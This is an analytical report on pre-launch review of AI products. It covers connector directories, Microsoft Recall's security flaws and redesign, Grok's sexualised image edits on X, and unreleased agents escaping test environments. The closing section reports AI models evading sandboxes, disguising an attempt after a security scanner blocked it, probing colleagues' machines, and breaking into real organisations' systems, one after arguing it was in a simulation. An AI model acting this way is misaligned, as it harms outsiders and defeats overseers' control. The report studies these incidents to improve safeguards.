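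Oddly, Anthropic controls the listing more tightly than the tool. According to Anthropic's guide to managing a listing, a reviewer has to approve a new icon or tagline. A developer can add a tool that deletes files without that approval, and needs it only to show the tool's name in the listing. Reviewing listings makes sense because a misleading one can trick people into connecting, but the tool can harm them after they connect.

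Anthropic handles its own plugins differently, in a way closer to OpenAI's approach. These packages contain files that Anthropic can inspect, and may include a server that runs on the user's computer. Because it has these files, Anthropic can repeat the validation and security scan from the first submission, and does so whenever the developer publishes a change. If the new version fails or needs human review, the directory keeps offering the old one. With a remote server, the AI company can compare the server's description of itself from day to day, but it would need access to the code, or regular tests from accounts the developer can't recognise, to find out whether the server's behaviour had changed.

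Anthropic collects the data that Claude sends to a connector in each tool call, along with the server's response, and shows developers their connectors' error rates and response times. These figures measure reliability, so a server that forwarded stolen mail without errors would still score well, and heavy use would raise its rank in the directory.

### Prior review or openness

An open directory has practical advantages. If all 10,000 public MCP servers sought a listing and a reviewer spent one working day on each (my assumption), the first round would take about 45 years of work at 220 days a year, not counting updates. Small developers would wait longest. A slow directory also wouldn't stop people from using unreviewed tools, since anyone with a connector's address can add it to Claude as a "Custom" connector, which Anthropic hasn't reviewed. A Community connector has at least passed a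 scan, and Anthropic can remove it from the directory if someone reports a problem.

The argument for prior review is that users are badly placed to vet tools themselves. Anthropic advises them to connect only to developers they trust, study the permissions a connector requests and watch for unexpected changes in its behaviour. Few people have the time or knowledge to do this, and they wouldn't be able to see the hidden copies anyway. Being listed in an official directory also makes a tool look safer, however it is labelled. MCP's maintainers observe that most assistants treat installing a tool as a sign of trust and make no further distinction. And if a connector leaks a user's mail, removing it from the directory protects only people who haven't connected it yet.

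I think the argument for openness is convincing for all but a few tools. A connector that looks up train times needs little more than a scan. One that reads private mail or can send messages should get a human review before anyone uses it, and again when it gains a new tool. Developers already have to declare what each tool reads and changes, so the companies have much of the information they would need to tell these connectors apart.

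Anthropic currently chooses connectors for closer review by how useful they are to Claude's users. This has some merit, since a fault in a popular connector harms more people. But a popular recipe finder could get a careful review while a little-used mail connector gets none, even though an attacker who wants one company's mail needs only one of its employees to connect it. Usefulness would be a better way to prioritize reviews among connectors with similar permissions.

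Even a good review covers only one developer's tools. OpenAI tells developers that approval in Claude's directory doesn't transfer to its own, so a server offered in both may go through two reviews, but neither set of reviewers knows which other tools a particular user will connect. Only the assistant has that information. It could block a session that has read private mail from calling an outside tool without approval, which would also limit the damage from tools the directory had wrongly approved. This would not stop a malicious mail tool from copying the messages it already handles, so directories would still need to review those tools closely.

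## Microsoft Recall: a launch withdrawn and redesigned

Microsoft planned to build Recall into new Windows PCs and switch it on by default, whereas users choose whether to connect an outside tool. Recall takes an image of the screen every few seconds and makes the images searchable. Microsoft announced it in May 2024, then postponed it five days before its planned release because researchers had shown how easily malware could copy the whole record. The version Microsoft released in April 2025 is much safer for its users but does little to protect people whose messages appear on someone else's screen.

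### The new permission

Recall runs only on Copilot+ PCs, which have a chip for running AI without an internet connection. AI on the PC extracts the text from each screenshot and builds an index, so a user can find a chart she saw last month without remembering which program it was in. In *Update on the Recall preview feature for Copilot+ PCs* (2024), Microsoft compares the result to a "photographic memory" and promises that the screenshots stay on the device.

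Recall's new permission was to read the screen continuously, whatever program was open, and keep the results in one place. The computer was already displaying everything Recall recorded, but much of what appears on a screen isn't kept afterwards, such as a bank's website or a message that the sender has set to disappear. The rest is scattered among many programs.

This makes theft much quicker. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont found in *Stealing everything you’ve ever typed or viewed on your own Windows PC* that the text from several days of work took up only about 90 kilobytes. If "several" means three, a year of text would take up about 11 megabytes, roughly the size of a few photographs.

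Recall also makes a break-in harder to investigate. Schneier (2024) published an argument on his security blog that investigators can currently work out what an attacker might have seen from the level of access they gained. On a computer with Recall, investigators would have to assume that the attacker had seen everything that had ever been on the screen. A company's opponents in a lawsuit could also request the Recall data and demand that the company keep the feature on.

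### Four weeks in 2024

Microsoft announced Recall on 20 May and planned to release it as a preview on 18 June, with the first Copilot+ PCs. By 22 May, privacy regulators were questioning the company about it, Meyer (2024) reported in *Privacy regulators quiz Microsoft over Windows’ incoming Recall AI feature*.

Beaumont, a former Microsoft employee, obtained the software before release and got it running on a computer without the special chip. Willison (2024) linked to his findings on 1 June. Recall saved the text it extracted as plain text in an ordinary database file in the user's own folder. Microsoft had said that the data was encrypted. That encryption would have hindered someone who stole the laptop, but Windows decrypted the data for any program that ran while the user was signed in, including malware.

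Beaumont tested this with an infostealer, a common type of malware that collects passwords and similar data. Microsoft's security software detected it but took more than ten minutes to act, and by then the malware had already taken his Recall data. Another researcher, Alexander Hagenah, released a tool called TotalRecall that extracted the database.

Other people who used the same PC could access the record too. Packet Storm's *Windows Recall Demands An Extraordinary Level Of Trust That Microsoft Hasnt Earned*, a copy of an Ars Technica article, describes a test in which a journalist opened another user's screenshots and database from an administrator account after clicking through just one Windows prompt.

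On 7 June Microsoft announced that Recall would be off by default, that users would have to prove their identity to search it, and that the images and the index would have better encryption. It kept the release date until 13 June, when it said that Recall would go first to the Windows Insider Program, whose members test unfinished versions of Windows. The new computers went on sale without their main AI feature, as Windows Central's *Microsoft postpones Windows Recall after major backlash* (2024) noted.

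Microsoft published a fuller redesign in September. According to a timeline by the blogger Vivian Voss, the company then missed a release window in October, gave testers the new version in November and made it generally available on Copilot+ PCs in April 2025.

### The first and final designs

| | First design | Final design | Threat the change answers | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default setting | On, unless the user clicked through options to disable it | Off, unless she turns it on | Recording people who don't know about the feature | Other people on her screen get no choice |
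| Encryption | Data readable by programs once she signed in | Separate key for each image, usable only in a protected area of memory | Malware or another account copying the stored files | Images that Recall has decrypted to show her |
| Identity check | None after signing in to Windows | Face or fingerprint check to search or change settings | Someone who sits down at her unlocked PC | A PIN can serve as a fallback |
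| Sensitive content | No automatic filter for financial information | Filter for passwords, identity numbers and card numbers, on by default | Theft of the most easily abused details | Whatever the filter misses, and most private conversation |
| Removal | She could turn it off and delete images | She can also remove the whole feature | Unwanted software staying on her PC | Recall on anyone else's PC |

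The new default probably protects the most people, because malware can't steal images that Recall never saved. Microsoft also said an employer can stop staff from saving images but can't turn saving on for them, which makes Recall less useful for watching employees.

For people who do turn it on, the encryption matters most. Microsoft's *Update on Recall security and privacy architecture* (2024) describes an "enclave", an area of memory that even an administrator can't read. A search works roughly like this:

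1. Recall saves each image in encrypted form. A security chip in the PC protects the keys, which work only inside the enclave.
2. The user opens Recall and shows her face or fingerprint.
3. The enclave searches the index and decrypts the matching images.
4. It passes the results to the Recall app, which runs outside the enclave and displays them.
5. After a time her authorisation expires, and she has to identify herself again.

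An infostealer that copies the files at any other time gets only encrypted data. The fourth step is the weak one because the image has to leave the enclave for the user to see it.

The identity check offers less protection against someone the user lives with. Beaumont reported that privacy specialists were extremely worried about domestic abuse, because a partner might use Recall to read months of private messages. Microsoft allows the PIN so that people don't lose their data if a sensor breaks, but a controlling partner may well know the PIN.

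### Microsoft's earlier internal review

Microsoft has published little about what it checked before the announcement. In its June post it mentioned "early internal testing", but only to describe how people had used Recall, for example to find a presentation or to exclude certain apps. It didn't mention any security findings.

In September, Microsoft listed three reviews of Recall. Its offensive security team had spent months examining the design and trying to break in, an outside company had done a separate security review, and Microsoft had assessed the feature's effects on matters such as privacy and fairness. Microsoft did not say when any of the reviews took place. All of them, including the months of internal testing, could have happened after the postponement, which was more than three months earlier.

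Directions on Microsoft (2024), an analysis firm, says that Recall received little or no external testing before it was announced because Microsoft wanted the launch to be a surprise. That would explain why outsiders found such basic faults so quickly, but it doesn't show what Microsoft's own staff knew. They may have missed the plain-text database, seen it and decided that Windows' existing protections were enough, or objected and been overruled. Each case would need a different remedy, such as better testers, a different standard for private data, or more power for the people who object. Beaumont asked Microsoft to review the internal decisions that led to the problem, but Microsoft hasn't published such a review.

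The timing was still better than with OpenAI's email connectors, where Radware reported the ShadowLeak flaw two weeks after customers received the feature. Beaumont published 17 days before Recall's planned release, so Microsoft could change the product before any buyer had months of screenshots on their PC. But this depended on a researcher getting the software early enough and on Microsoft listening.

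Microsoft planned the June release as a preview to learn how people would use Recall, but turning the feature on by default on every new Copilot+ PC was hardly a staged rollout. Microsoft already had volunteers who could test it. When it postponed Recall, it said it typically collects their feedback before a wider release. If it had given them Recall before setting a public date, it would have given up a surprise announcement but probably avoided most of the trouble that followed.

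Eleven months passed between Recall's announcement and its general release. Some of the work done in that time would have been necessary anyway, but it would have been easier before computer makers began using the feature to sell machines.

### People on the other side of the screen

Suppose a woman sends a friend a message about her health and sets it to disappear after a day. If the friend opens the message on a PC with Recall, the PC may keep an image of it. Beaumont found that the first version kept messages even after the user deleted them or an app deleted them automatically. The final version lets the friend limit how long Recall stores images and exclude particular apps, but the sender can't control either setting. She bears a risk from a tool she didn't choose, as do people who appear in AI-generated images without having used the generator.

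The same applies to customers whose records an employee opens at work. Beaumont pointed out that thieves could collect an insurer's customer data from computers that had only displayed it, without the insurer noticing a breach. Microsoft's filter may remove card numbers, but it isn't designed to detect confidential conversations.

In May 2025, the messaging service Signal began blocking Recall by default on Windows 11. *By Default, Signal Doesn't Recall* (jlund, 2025) explains that Microsoft gave app developers no specific setting for keeping their content out of Recall. Signal therefore used a Windows feature meant to stop people from copying films. Signal marks its window as protected content, so any screenshot of it comes out blank.

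The block also prevents legitimate screenshots and can interfere with screen readers and magnifiers. Signal lets users turn it off after a warning. The setting covers only the computer it is on, so a sender's protection also depends on the recipient's setting. But because blocking is on by default, the sender has some protection even if neither person has heard of Recall.

Microsoft already excludes private browsing windows in supported browsers, and Signal argues that private messages deserve at least the same caution. This seems right to the extent that Microsoft can identify messaging apps. It could exclude them by default and let users who want a searchable record of their chats add them back. Some users would lose useful searches, and the exclusion wouldn't cover private messages shown in an ordinary browser window, but the person who wants a messaging app recorded would be the one who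 has to change the setting.

### The 2026 finding and Microsoft's reply

Hagenah attacked Recall again after the redesign, this time at the fourth step of a search. iTnews' *Microsoft says new Windows Recall bypass isn't a vulnerability* describes his method. The program that displays the timeline has no protection against other software running under the same user account. Malware can insert its own code into that program, wait until the user identifies herself, and request images and text just as the timeline would. It doesn't need administrator rights or a way to break the encryption, which Hagenah considers sound.

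Hagenah reported this to Microsoft on 6 March 2026. Microsoft closed the case on 3 April, saying the behaviour was within Recall's documented security design. Thurrott's *Microsoft Denies a New Recall Security Vulnerability Claim* sides with Microsoft, arguing that Recall protects data as Microsoft always said it would and that a signed-in user can run a malicious app. PC Gamer's *Cybersecurity experts raise the alarm over Windows Recall again* suggests that a full fix would probably require rebuilding the foundations of Windows.

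Microsoft has a fair point about the documents, because it stated in September 2024 that the Recall app ran outside the enclave and that the design treated it as untrusted. But it also claimed that the time limit on each authorisation restricted malware trying to "ride along" when a user identified herself, and Hagenah's tool rides along in this way. Microsoft's own rules don't require it to fix behaviour that it considers part of the design, but classifying the behaviour that way doesn't make the data safer.

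The redesign still helps against this kind of malware. In 2024 an infostealer could take the record whenever it ran, while Hagenah's main attack has to wait for the user to open Recall. It gets few chances if the user searches once a month, but daily users are not much better protected against malware that can wait. According to daily.dev's *Microsoft’s Windows Recall still allows silent data extraction*, Beaumont has confirmed the problem independently.

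Hagenah also reported that he could extract screenshots and read some metadata without an identity check, and delete Recall's data from a standard account. These claims are harder to reconcile with the published design, because Microsoft says images are available only after the user passes an identity check. iTnews doesn't report a separate reply from Microsoft to them.

There is little evidence of real attacks so far. GeekWire's *One year after its rocky launch, Microsoft’s Windows Recall still raises security* (2026) claims that malicious hackers have already written code to steal Recall's images, but it names no victim or malware and refers readers to a technical overview by Beaumont.

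### Recall in 2026

In April 2026 fewer than 10% of Windows 11 PCs could run Recall, according to GeekWire. Some organisations had also advised against using it, including the University of Pennsylvania, whose security office urged administrators shortly before the general release to disable it. Windows Central's *You won* reported in January, citing unnamed sources, that Microsoft believed Recall had failed in its current form and was looking for ways to develop the idea, perhaps under another name.

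By October Microsoft was testing a more limited alternative called Context Vault. TechRadar's *Windows 11 could get a very different take on Recall* describes a tool that captures nothing automatically and holds only what users choose to put into it. This would address most objections to the scope of Recall's permissions, though a user could still add someone else's message.

Microsoft is also giving its Copilot assistant broader access to the same PCs. On 7 October it announced that Copilot would be able to consult local files and recent activity and, with the user's permission, move files and change settings. Mynavi News' *Microsoft Copilot+ PCの新機能、エージェントタスクをローカル処理* (2026) describes a demonstration in which Copilot read an accountant's email, collected tax documents from several folders, compressed them and drafted a reply. The task took about a minute and, according to Microsoft, used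 no cloud service. Mynavi News doesn't report whether Copilot will use Recall's images.

Processing on the device keeps the tax documents away from Microsoft's servers, but it wouldn't stop someone posing as an accountant from asking for them. Recall only stores and displays what the user has seen, while the new assistant also acts on text that a stranger can write. If Microsoft lets it send the reply as well as draft it, it will have all three parts of the lethal trifecta. The reviews Microsoft listed for Recall in 2024 covered a feature that couldn't do any of this, so they can't show that the new assistant is safe.

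## Grok image editing on X: harm to people who never used the tool

Recall keeps other people's messages on one user's PC. In December 2025 the social network X exposed outsiders much more directly, by letting its users have the chatbot Grok alter photographs that other people had posted. By outside estimates, Grok then published between 1.8 and 3 million sexualised images in less than two weeks, and thousands of them appear to show children. People could become targets without using Grok or even having an account on X.

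### What the edit button changed

Elon Musk's company xAI makes Grok and owns X. An "edit image" button appeared just before Christmas and worked on any image on the platform, according to an AFP report in Antena 3's *UE interzice aplicațiile care „dezbracă” oameni*. Newswav's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images* dates the feature to 29 December. Users could also ask Grok's public account on X to alter a picture, and it would post the result there.

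Other companies already offered "nudifying" tools that could make such images, and xAI had given Grok a "Spicy Mode" for sexual content in August 2025, as TechSpot's *Grok generating thousands AI undressing deepfakes every hour* notes. On X, the photograph, the tool and the audience were all in one place, whereas someone using a separate tool has to save a woman's photograph, upload it and then find somewhere to post the result.

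The change let Grok work from any picture on X, including those taken by a friend or a newspaper, so anyone pictured there could now become a victim. Deleting an altered image wouldn't remove copies that others had saved.

Use of the feature rose sharply on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini. Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before and more than 4.4 million in the nine days after, about 14 times as many. A reviewer who looked only at the first few days would have badly underestimated how many images Grok would post.

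### How many images, and of whom

AI Forensics published *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) on 5 January, four days after the end of the sampling period given in Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok*. The New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit that Musk had sued in 2023 over its research on X, published larger estimates on 22 January. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) describes how both organisations reached their figures.

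| Source | Sample | Period | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | Over 20,000 images and 50,000 requests | 25 December to 1 January | Google's Gemini model judged ages | 53% of images showed people in "minimal attire"; 2% showed someone who looked 18 or younger |
| New York Times | 525,000 images | 1 to 7 January | Two AI models, with a selection checked by hand | At least 41% sexualised images of women, or 1.8 million of 4.4 million |
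| CCDH | 20,000 images chosen at random | 29 December to 8 January | AI-assisted analysis | 65% sexualised, or about 3 million of 4.6 million, including some 23,000 of children |

The New York Times counted only women and called its estimate conservative, while CCDH also counted men and children. This difference probably explains part of the gap between the Times's 41% and CCDH's 65%. CCDH classified 12,995 of its 20,000 sampled images as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Chance explains almost none of the gap, because random variation in a sample that large would change CCDH's estimated total by only about 30,000 images either way.

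The definition of "sexualised" matters more. CCDH counted an image as sexualised if, for example, it showed someone in a sexual position or in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear. Musk's picture of himself would qualify, so the totals include some images that their subjects wanted. None of the three estimates shows how many.

The figure for children is much less precise because it is based on only 101 such images in CCDH's sample. Sampling error alone could put the total between about 19,000 and 28,000, and mistakes in judging age could widen that range. If the analysis wrongly flagged one image in every 1,000, about 20 of the 101 would be errors. It may also have missed some children. AI Forensics' 2% figure can't be used to check this estimate because it includes 18-year-olds and images that weren't sexual.

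*Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) refers to "at least 23,000" images of child sexual abuse. That is too strong, because 23,000 is the middle of the range and CCDH's definition may cover some images that the law doesn't. Even the low end of the range would be terrible for a feature less than two weeks old.

These estimates cover only images that Grok posted publicly on X, not those people made privately in Grok's separate app. Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* reports an Internet Watch Foundation finding that users had made sexual imagery of children aged 11 to 13 with the app. The estimates also count images rather than people, so the number of victims is unknown.

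### X's restrictions and what still worked

The first apparent admission came from Grok's own account, which posted that "we've identified lapses in safeguards and are urgently fixing them". *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) quoted the post on 3 January. A chatbot's post is weak evidence of what the company knew or was doing, much like the Replit agent's claim that it had panicked. An X spokesperson put the responsibility on users, saying that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it.

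On 8 January (9 January according to Newswav), X limited image creation through Grok's account to people who paid for certain premium features. The number of images fell sharply, but anyone willing to pay could still use Grok to edit photographs of women on X.

Around 14 January, X went further and said it would no longer let anyone, paying or not, use Grok's account to make images of real people in revealing clothing. It said it had "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation and non-consensual nudity. IT Brief UK's *Ofcom probes X over Grok deepfake sexual imagery risk* (2026) reports that Grok would also stop "undressing" real people in places where this is illegal. If that block depends on the user's location, it does little to protect a woman in Britain when someone in a country without such a law alters her picture.

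The new rules only partly worked. When Conger and colleagues looked at Grok's output afterwards, it mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. The restrictions also didn't cover Grok's app or website, where users could still make sexual content in private. In later tests by Reuters, Grok still produced sexualised images after the testers said the people in them did not consent, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026).

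The leotards suggest that X had blocked a type of clothing more effectively than it had blocked the harm. A rule against making anyone in a photograph look more undressed would be harder to get around, though a classifier would have to compare the original and edited images and would sometimes be wrong. X also needed to apply the rule to every route to the image generator. Closing only the public route reduces public humiliation, but someone can still make an image in the app and post it by hand.

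X and xAI did not respond to the New York Times' questions about the estimates. On 6 January, X's head of product, Nikita Bier, had announced the highest engagement in the company's history, without mentioning the images. Record engagement could make a platform reluctant to switch off a popular feature in its first week, though the announcement doesn't prove that the images caused the record.

Even a complete block on Grok wouldn't rid X of such images. In *Sexualized images on X*, written for the non-profit AlgorithmWatch, Marsh says that the problem extends well beyond Grok and that X blocked the group's research into it.

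### The duty to assess a function before launch

Article 34 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms (those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU) to assess the systemic risks of their services at least once a year. They must also do this before deploying a function that is likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The risks include illegal content, gender-based violence and harm to children. Article 35 requires platforms to reduce the risks they find.

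This trigger suits a change like the edit button better than the EU Code of Practice does, because it depends on what a function does to a platform and not on how capable the model is. But the platform still makes the first decision about whether the impact is likely to be "critical". The button gave image-editing tools millions of new photographs and a public outlet, so X would have had a poor argument if it had claimed that similar tools already existed.

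The European Commission opened formal proceedings against X on 26 January 2026. According to *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), it would examine whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of building Grok's functions into the platform, and whether X carried out a special risk assessment of those functions and sent it to the Commission before deploying them. The Commission said that the risks "seem to have materialised", but opening a case isn't a finding that X broke the law.

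The Commission also extended an older investigation into X's recommender system, the software that chooses which posts people see. PPC Land's *Europe confronts X over Grok risks* explains that X was switching to a system based on Grok. A recommender affects how many people see an image after Grok has posted it.

Vergnolle reports, from her own unpublished study, that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned or assessed Grok. In one, X called child sexual abuse material a "highly adversarial area" but classed its spread as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that X should have covered all three variants of Grok she identifies, because each is either part of X or a related system, though X might say that Grok is a separate service.

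Her argument about scope is persuasive, at least for a button inside X itself. But the annual reports don't show whether X carried out the special assessment. A report written before December couldn't have covered the edit button, and X might have assessed the button separately. The Commission is investigating whether it did, among other things.

### Where the two investigations stand

The Commission had still not decided the case on 3 December 2026, when Vergnolle's article appeared, and X had not been penalised over Grok under the Act. X's only fine under the Act, €120 million in December 2025, concerned advertising transparency, researchers' access to data and interface design, according to The Paypers' *European Commission probes X over Grok under Digital Services Act*. In January 2026 the Commission had also ordered X to keep all its internal documents about Grok until the end of the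 year, according to The Decoder's *UK regulator investigates X over Grok AI's role in generating sexualized deepfakes*.

Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, contacted X on 5 January, gave it four days to explain itself and opened a formal investigation on 12 January. *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes* (Mann, 2026) lists the duties at issue, which include updating the risk assessments for illegal content and for children before making any "significant change" to the service. This appears to be a lower bar than the EU's "critical impact", and it would be hard to argue that the edit button didn't meet it.

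On 14 October, Ofcom narrowed the case to concentrate on illegal content, which still includes intimate images made without consent and child sexual abuse material, according to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). It set aside the duties concerning content that is legal for adults but harmful to children, without making any finding on them. Ofcom's evidence had exposed a gap in X's age checks for pornography. X then fixed the gap, which had little to do with Grok.

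Ofcom hasn't published a provisional decision and aims to give another update before the end of the year. It can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. However, it can't investigate the standalone Grok service for producing illegal images, because the Online Safety Act doesn't cover that kind of generation, according to Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns*. Ofcom's power to act on an image can therefore depend on whether the user made it with Grok on X or with the standalone service.

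Musk accused the UK of looking for an excuse for censorship. Ofcom says it doesn't tell platforms which posts to remove, and judges only whether they have taken appropriate steps to protect people from illegal content. The duty to update a risk assessment is fairly consistent with that, since a company can meet it without deleting any post.

### The EU ban from 2 December 2026

Since 2 December, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that generate or manipulate child sexual abuse material. It also bans systems that generate or manipulate realistic imagery or audio of an identifiable person's "intimate parts", or of that person in sexually explicit activities, without their explicit consent. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) quotes the wording and gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

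A general image tool doesn't break the rule merely because someone could misuse it. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026), an analysis by an Irish law firm, explains that a provider can break it in either of two ways:

- the provider intends the system to produce the banned material;
- the material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible" result, which users can get without significant technical changes, and the system lacks adequate safeguards to prevent it and correct misuse.

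Grok would fall under the second. The test gives developers a strong reason to check before launch, because trying to reproduce a result is the quickest way to learn whether it is reproducible. William Fry also doubts that terms of use alone could satisfy the rule. So a warning that users will face consequences, like the one X gave in January, would probably not be enough.

The ban may still miss many of the images that led to it. UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect* mentions one of Sweden's deputy prime minister in a bikini, but a bikini picture doesn't obviously show intimate parts. Much of CCDH's total could fall outside the ban for the same reason. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that the Commission has published draft guidelines on how the ban applies, with comments open until 8 January 2027.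 The final version may clarify whether the ban covers such images.

Enforcement has started unevenly. The German think tank Agora Digitale Transformation found that nine of the ten most popular "undressing" websites in the EU were still accessible on the first day, UA.News reports, and Austria, Belgium and Croatia hadn't yet appointed authorities to supervise the AI Act. But the Commission sent Google, Apple and Meta questions that day about such apps on their services.

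Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed another rule when it hadn't enforced the ones it had. She has a point about X, which already had duties under Article 34. But the ban also applies to small companies and standalone apps that Article 34 doesn't cover.

### What a review could have found in days

A reviewer in December 2025 could easily have foreseen that people would use the new button to make fake sexual images of real people. Mr. Deepfakes, a forum for fake sexual videos, hosted 43,000 of them depicting 3,800 real people at its peak in 2023. People evidently wanted such material, and the button would make it easier to produce. Neither X nor xAI appears to have published a review of the feature, so it isn't clear whether anyone raised this risk before launch.

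These are the questions I would expect a review to ask, with tests that a small team could run in a few days:

| Question | Test |
|---|---|
| Will Grok sexualise a real person? | Adult volunteers supply their own photographs and agree to the test; testers repeat each request in many wordings |
| Does it recognise children? | Request harmless changes of clothing in pictures that appear to show children, and check that Grok refuses |
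| What will people ask for? | Classify a random sample of the image requests that users already send to Grok |
| Can the person in the picture stop it? | Volunteers look for altered pictures of themselves, report them and time the removal |
| Do the limits apply everywhere? | Repeat the tests through the button, Grok's account, the app and the website |

The second test has to use harmless edits because creating sexual images of children is illegal in many countries, even for research. The test is stricter than the product needs to be, since some parents will want to add a funny hat to a picture of their son. But the system has to be able to tell when a picture shows a child before it can apply a special rule to it.

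The third test puts no one else at risk, because the reviewers read requests without producing any images. It might understate the problem, since an edit button beside every photograph would attract people who had never thought of asking for an edit. A trial with a few thousand ordinary users would help, if Grok recorded all their requests but edited only their own pictures.

Neither test would need a large sample. If half of all requests were sexual, a sample of 20 would almost certainly include several. Sexualised images of children made up about 0.5% of CCDH's sample. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one at that rate, a reviewer would need about 600 images:

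3 / 0.005 = 600

Before the surge, Grok was posting about 24 images a minute, so it would have posted 600 in 25 minutes. If problem images had been ten times rarer, the reviewer would have needed about 6,000 images, or just over four hours of output. Monitoring from the first day could have caught the problem before New Year's Eve, even if nobody had tested the tool in advance.

With these results, X could have launched a narrower feature. Letting users edit only pictures they had posted themselves would have stopped them from altering a stranger's photograph with one click, although they could still have saved the photograph and reposted it. Keeping the results private until the user chose to share them would have stopped Grok from publishing abuse automatically. X could also have let users edit other people's pictures only if those people had opted in. These limits would have made some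 harmless jokes and photo repairs harder, but they would have protected people who had never heard of the feature from its easiest misuse.

Checking the output after a full launch is a much bigger job than running these tests. At the peak, Grok posted nearly half a million images a day. Vergnolle cites internal documents that reportedly put Grok's safety team at two or three people for most of 2025. By the final quarter of that year, Grok had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users. A team that size could have run the tests in the table but couldn't have handled the victims' reports after a full launch, which was a good reason to start with a small group.

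## Internet access for agents in testing and internal use

Unlike X's edit button, AI agents can harm outsiders before release, because developers give unreleased models tools and network access during training, testing and everyday staff work. In 2026 models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems during tests, and both companies suspended some of their work while they tightened access. A review tied to the public launch would have come too late to prevent the break-ins.

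The version under test can also be more dangerous than the one customers get. Testers often switch off the filters that will protect the released product so they can find out the most a model can do. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* adds that models in development may not have finished their safety training.

The published rules only partly cover agents in testing and internal use. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework can apply to an agent that only staff use. But OpenAI applies the risk assessments in its newer Frontier Governance Framework to released models, and to internal models only "in some cases", where a model might circumvent oversight.

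### OpenAI's long-running model

By mid-2026 OpenAI was making limited internal use of a general-purpose model built to work alone for very long periods. In May the company had announced that the model had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the model's persistence on long tasks also led it to get around limits on its access.

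OpenAI doesn't list everything the model was permitted to do. In its examples, the model could run code and command-line tools inside a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to block access to the outside, and it could post to the company's Slack.

In one test, the model worked on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI told it to post its results only to Slack, but the contest's instructions were to submit them on GitHub. The model spent an hour looking for a weakness in the sandbox, found one and submitted its results publicly. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other entrants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cite it. One of those entries came from Anthropic's Opus 4.7, which another company was testing on the same contest.

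This leak did little damage, and the other entrants presumably welcomed it. But closing the submission would have been just as ineffective if the model had published private data. Earlier models had given up when they met the same kind of obstacle, so the sandbox may have looked secure mainly because no model had tried for long enough to get past it. Developers need to retest old restrictions when they apply them to a more persistent model.

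In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to the problem it was working on. After a security scanner blocked it, the model disguised its next attempt and told its user it was doing so. OpenAI's controls checked each action separately, and each step could look acceptable on its own.

OpenAI paused internal use because of "incidents like these". It doesn't say how many there were or how long the pause lasted. Before restoring limited access, it made four changes:

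- it turned the failures it had seen into new tests;
- it trained the model to remember instructions better during long sessions;
- it added a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it and alert the user;
- it made the model's actions easier for users to inspect.

OpenAI then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions, though OpenAI gives no figures. It judged the missed actions to be low in severity. One was a command to stop every program the model had permission to stop on that machine, which failed only because it timed out. In another, the model explored other computers without a good reason and tried unsuccessfully to get into some that belonged to its user's colleagues. Testers will underestimate the risk if they score such actions only by the damage they did and ignore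 the damage they could have done.

A user can resume a paused session if the monitor's alarm seems false to her. She probably understands the task better than the monitor does, but she also wants it finished, so she may dismiss a real alarm. In the Claude Code experiment, testers approved most of the dangerous commands, which is a reason to have someone else review at least the serious alarms.

OpenAI published this account on 20 July and reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks since access resumed. The next day it disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a test environment and reached Hugging Face's live systems. The new monitoring was a condition for staff use, but the breach happened during an evaluation. In its technical report on the breach, OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have prompted it to respond sooner.

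### Anthropic's unchecked internet connection

The Hugging Face disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude had broken into real systems belonging to three organisations. All six were "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which the model has to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. An outside company, Irregular, had built the test environment.

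Anthropic told Claude that it had no internet access, but the test machines were connected to the internet, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew. The prompts also set no limits on where Claude could look for the hidden information. So Claude's permissions were much broader than Anthropic thought it had granted.

Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January 2026, in records that its first search had missed.

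| Model | Harm to outsiders | What it did about signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | Broke into third parties' systems | Anthropic has not yet studied this case in depth |
| Opus 4.7 | Downloaded a company's user data and deleted records | Recognised the company as real and continued |
| Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems, then entered a security company's database | Argued that it was in a simulation and continued |
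| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Eventually concluded that the target was real and stopped |

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, so a few hundred trial runs would probably have shown nothing wrong. But a reviewer could have found the open connection before the first exercise began by trying to load a public web page from each test machine, and checking what a system can reach often takes far less work than measuring how it behaves once it has access.

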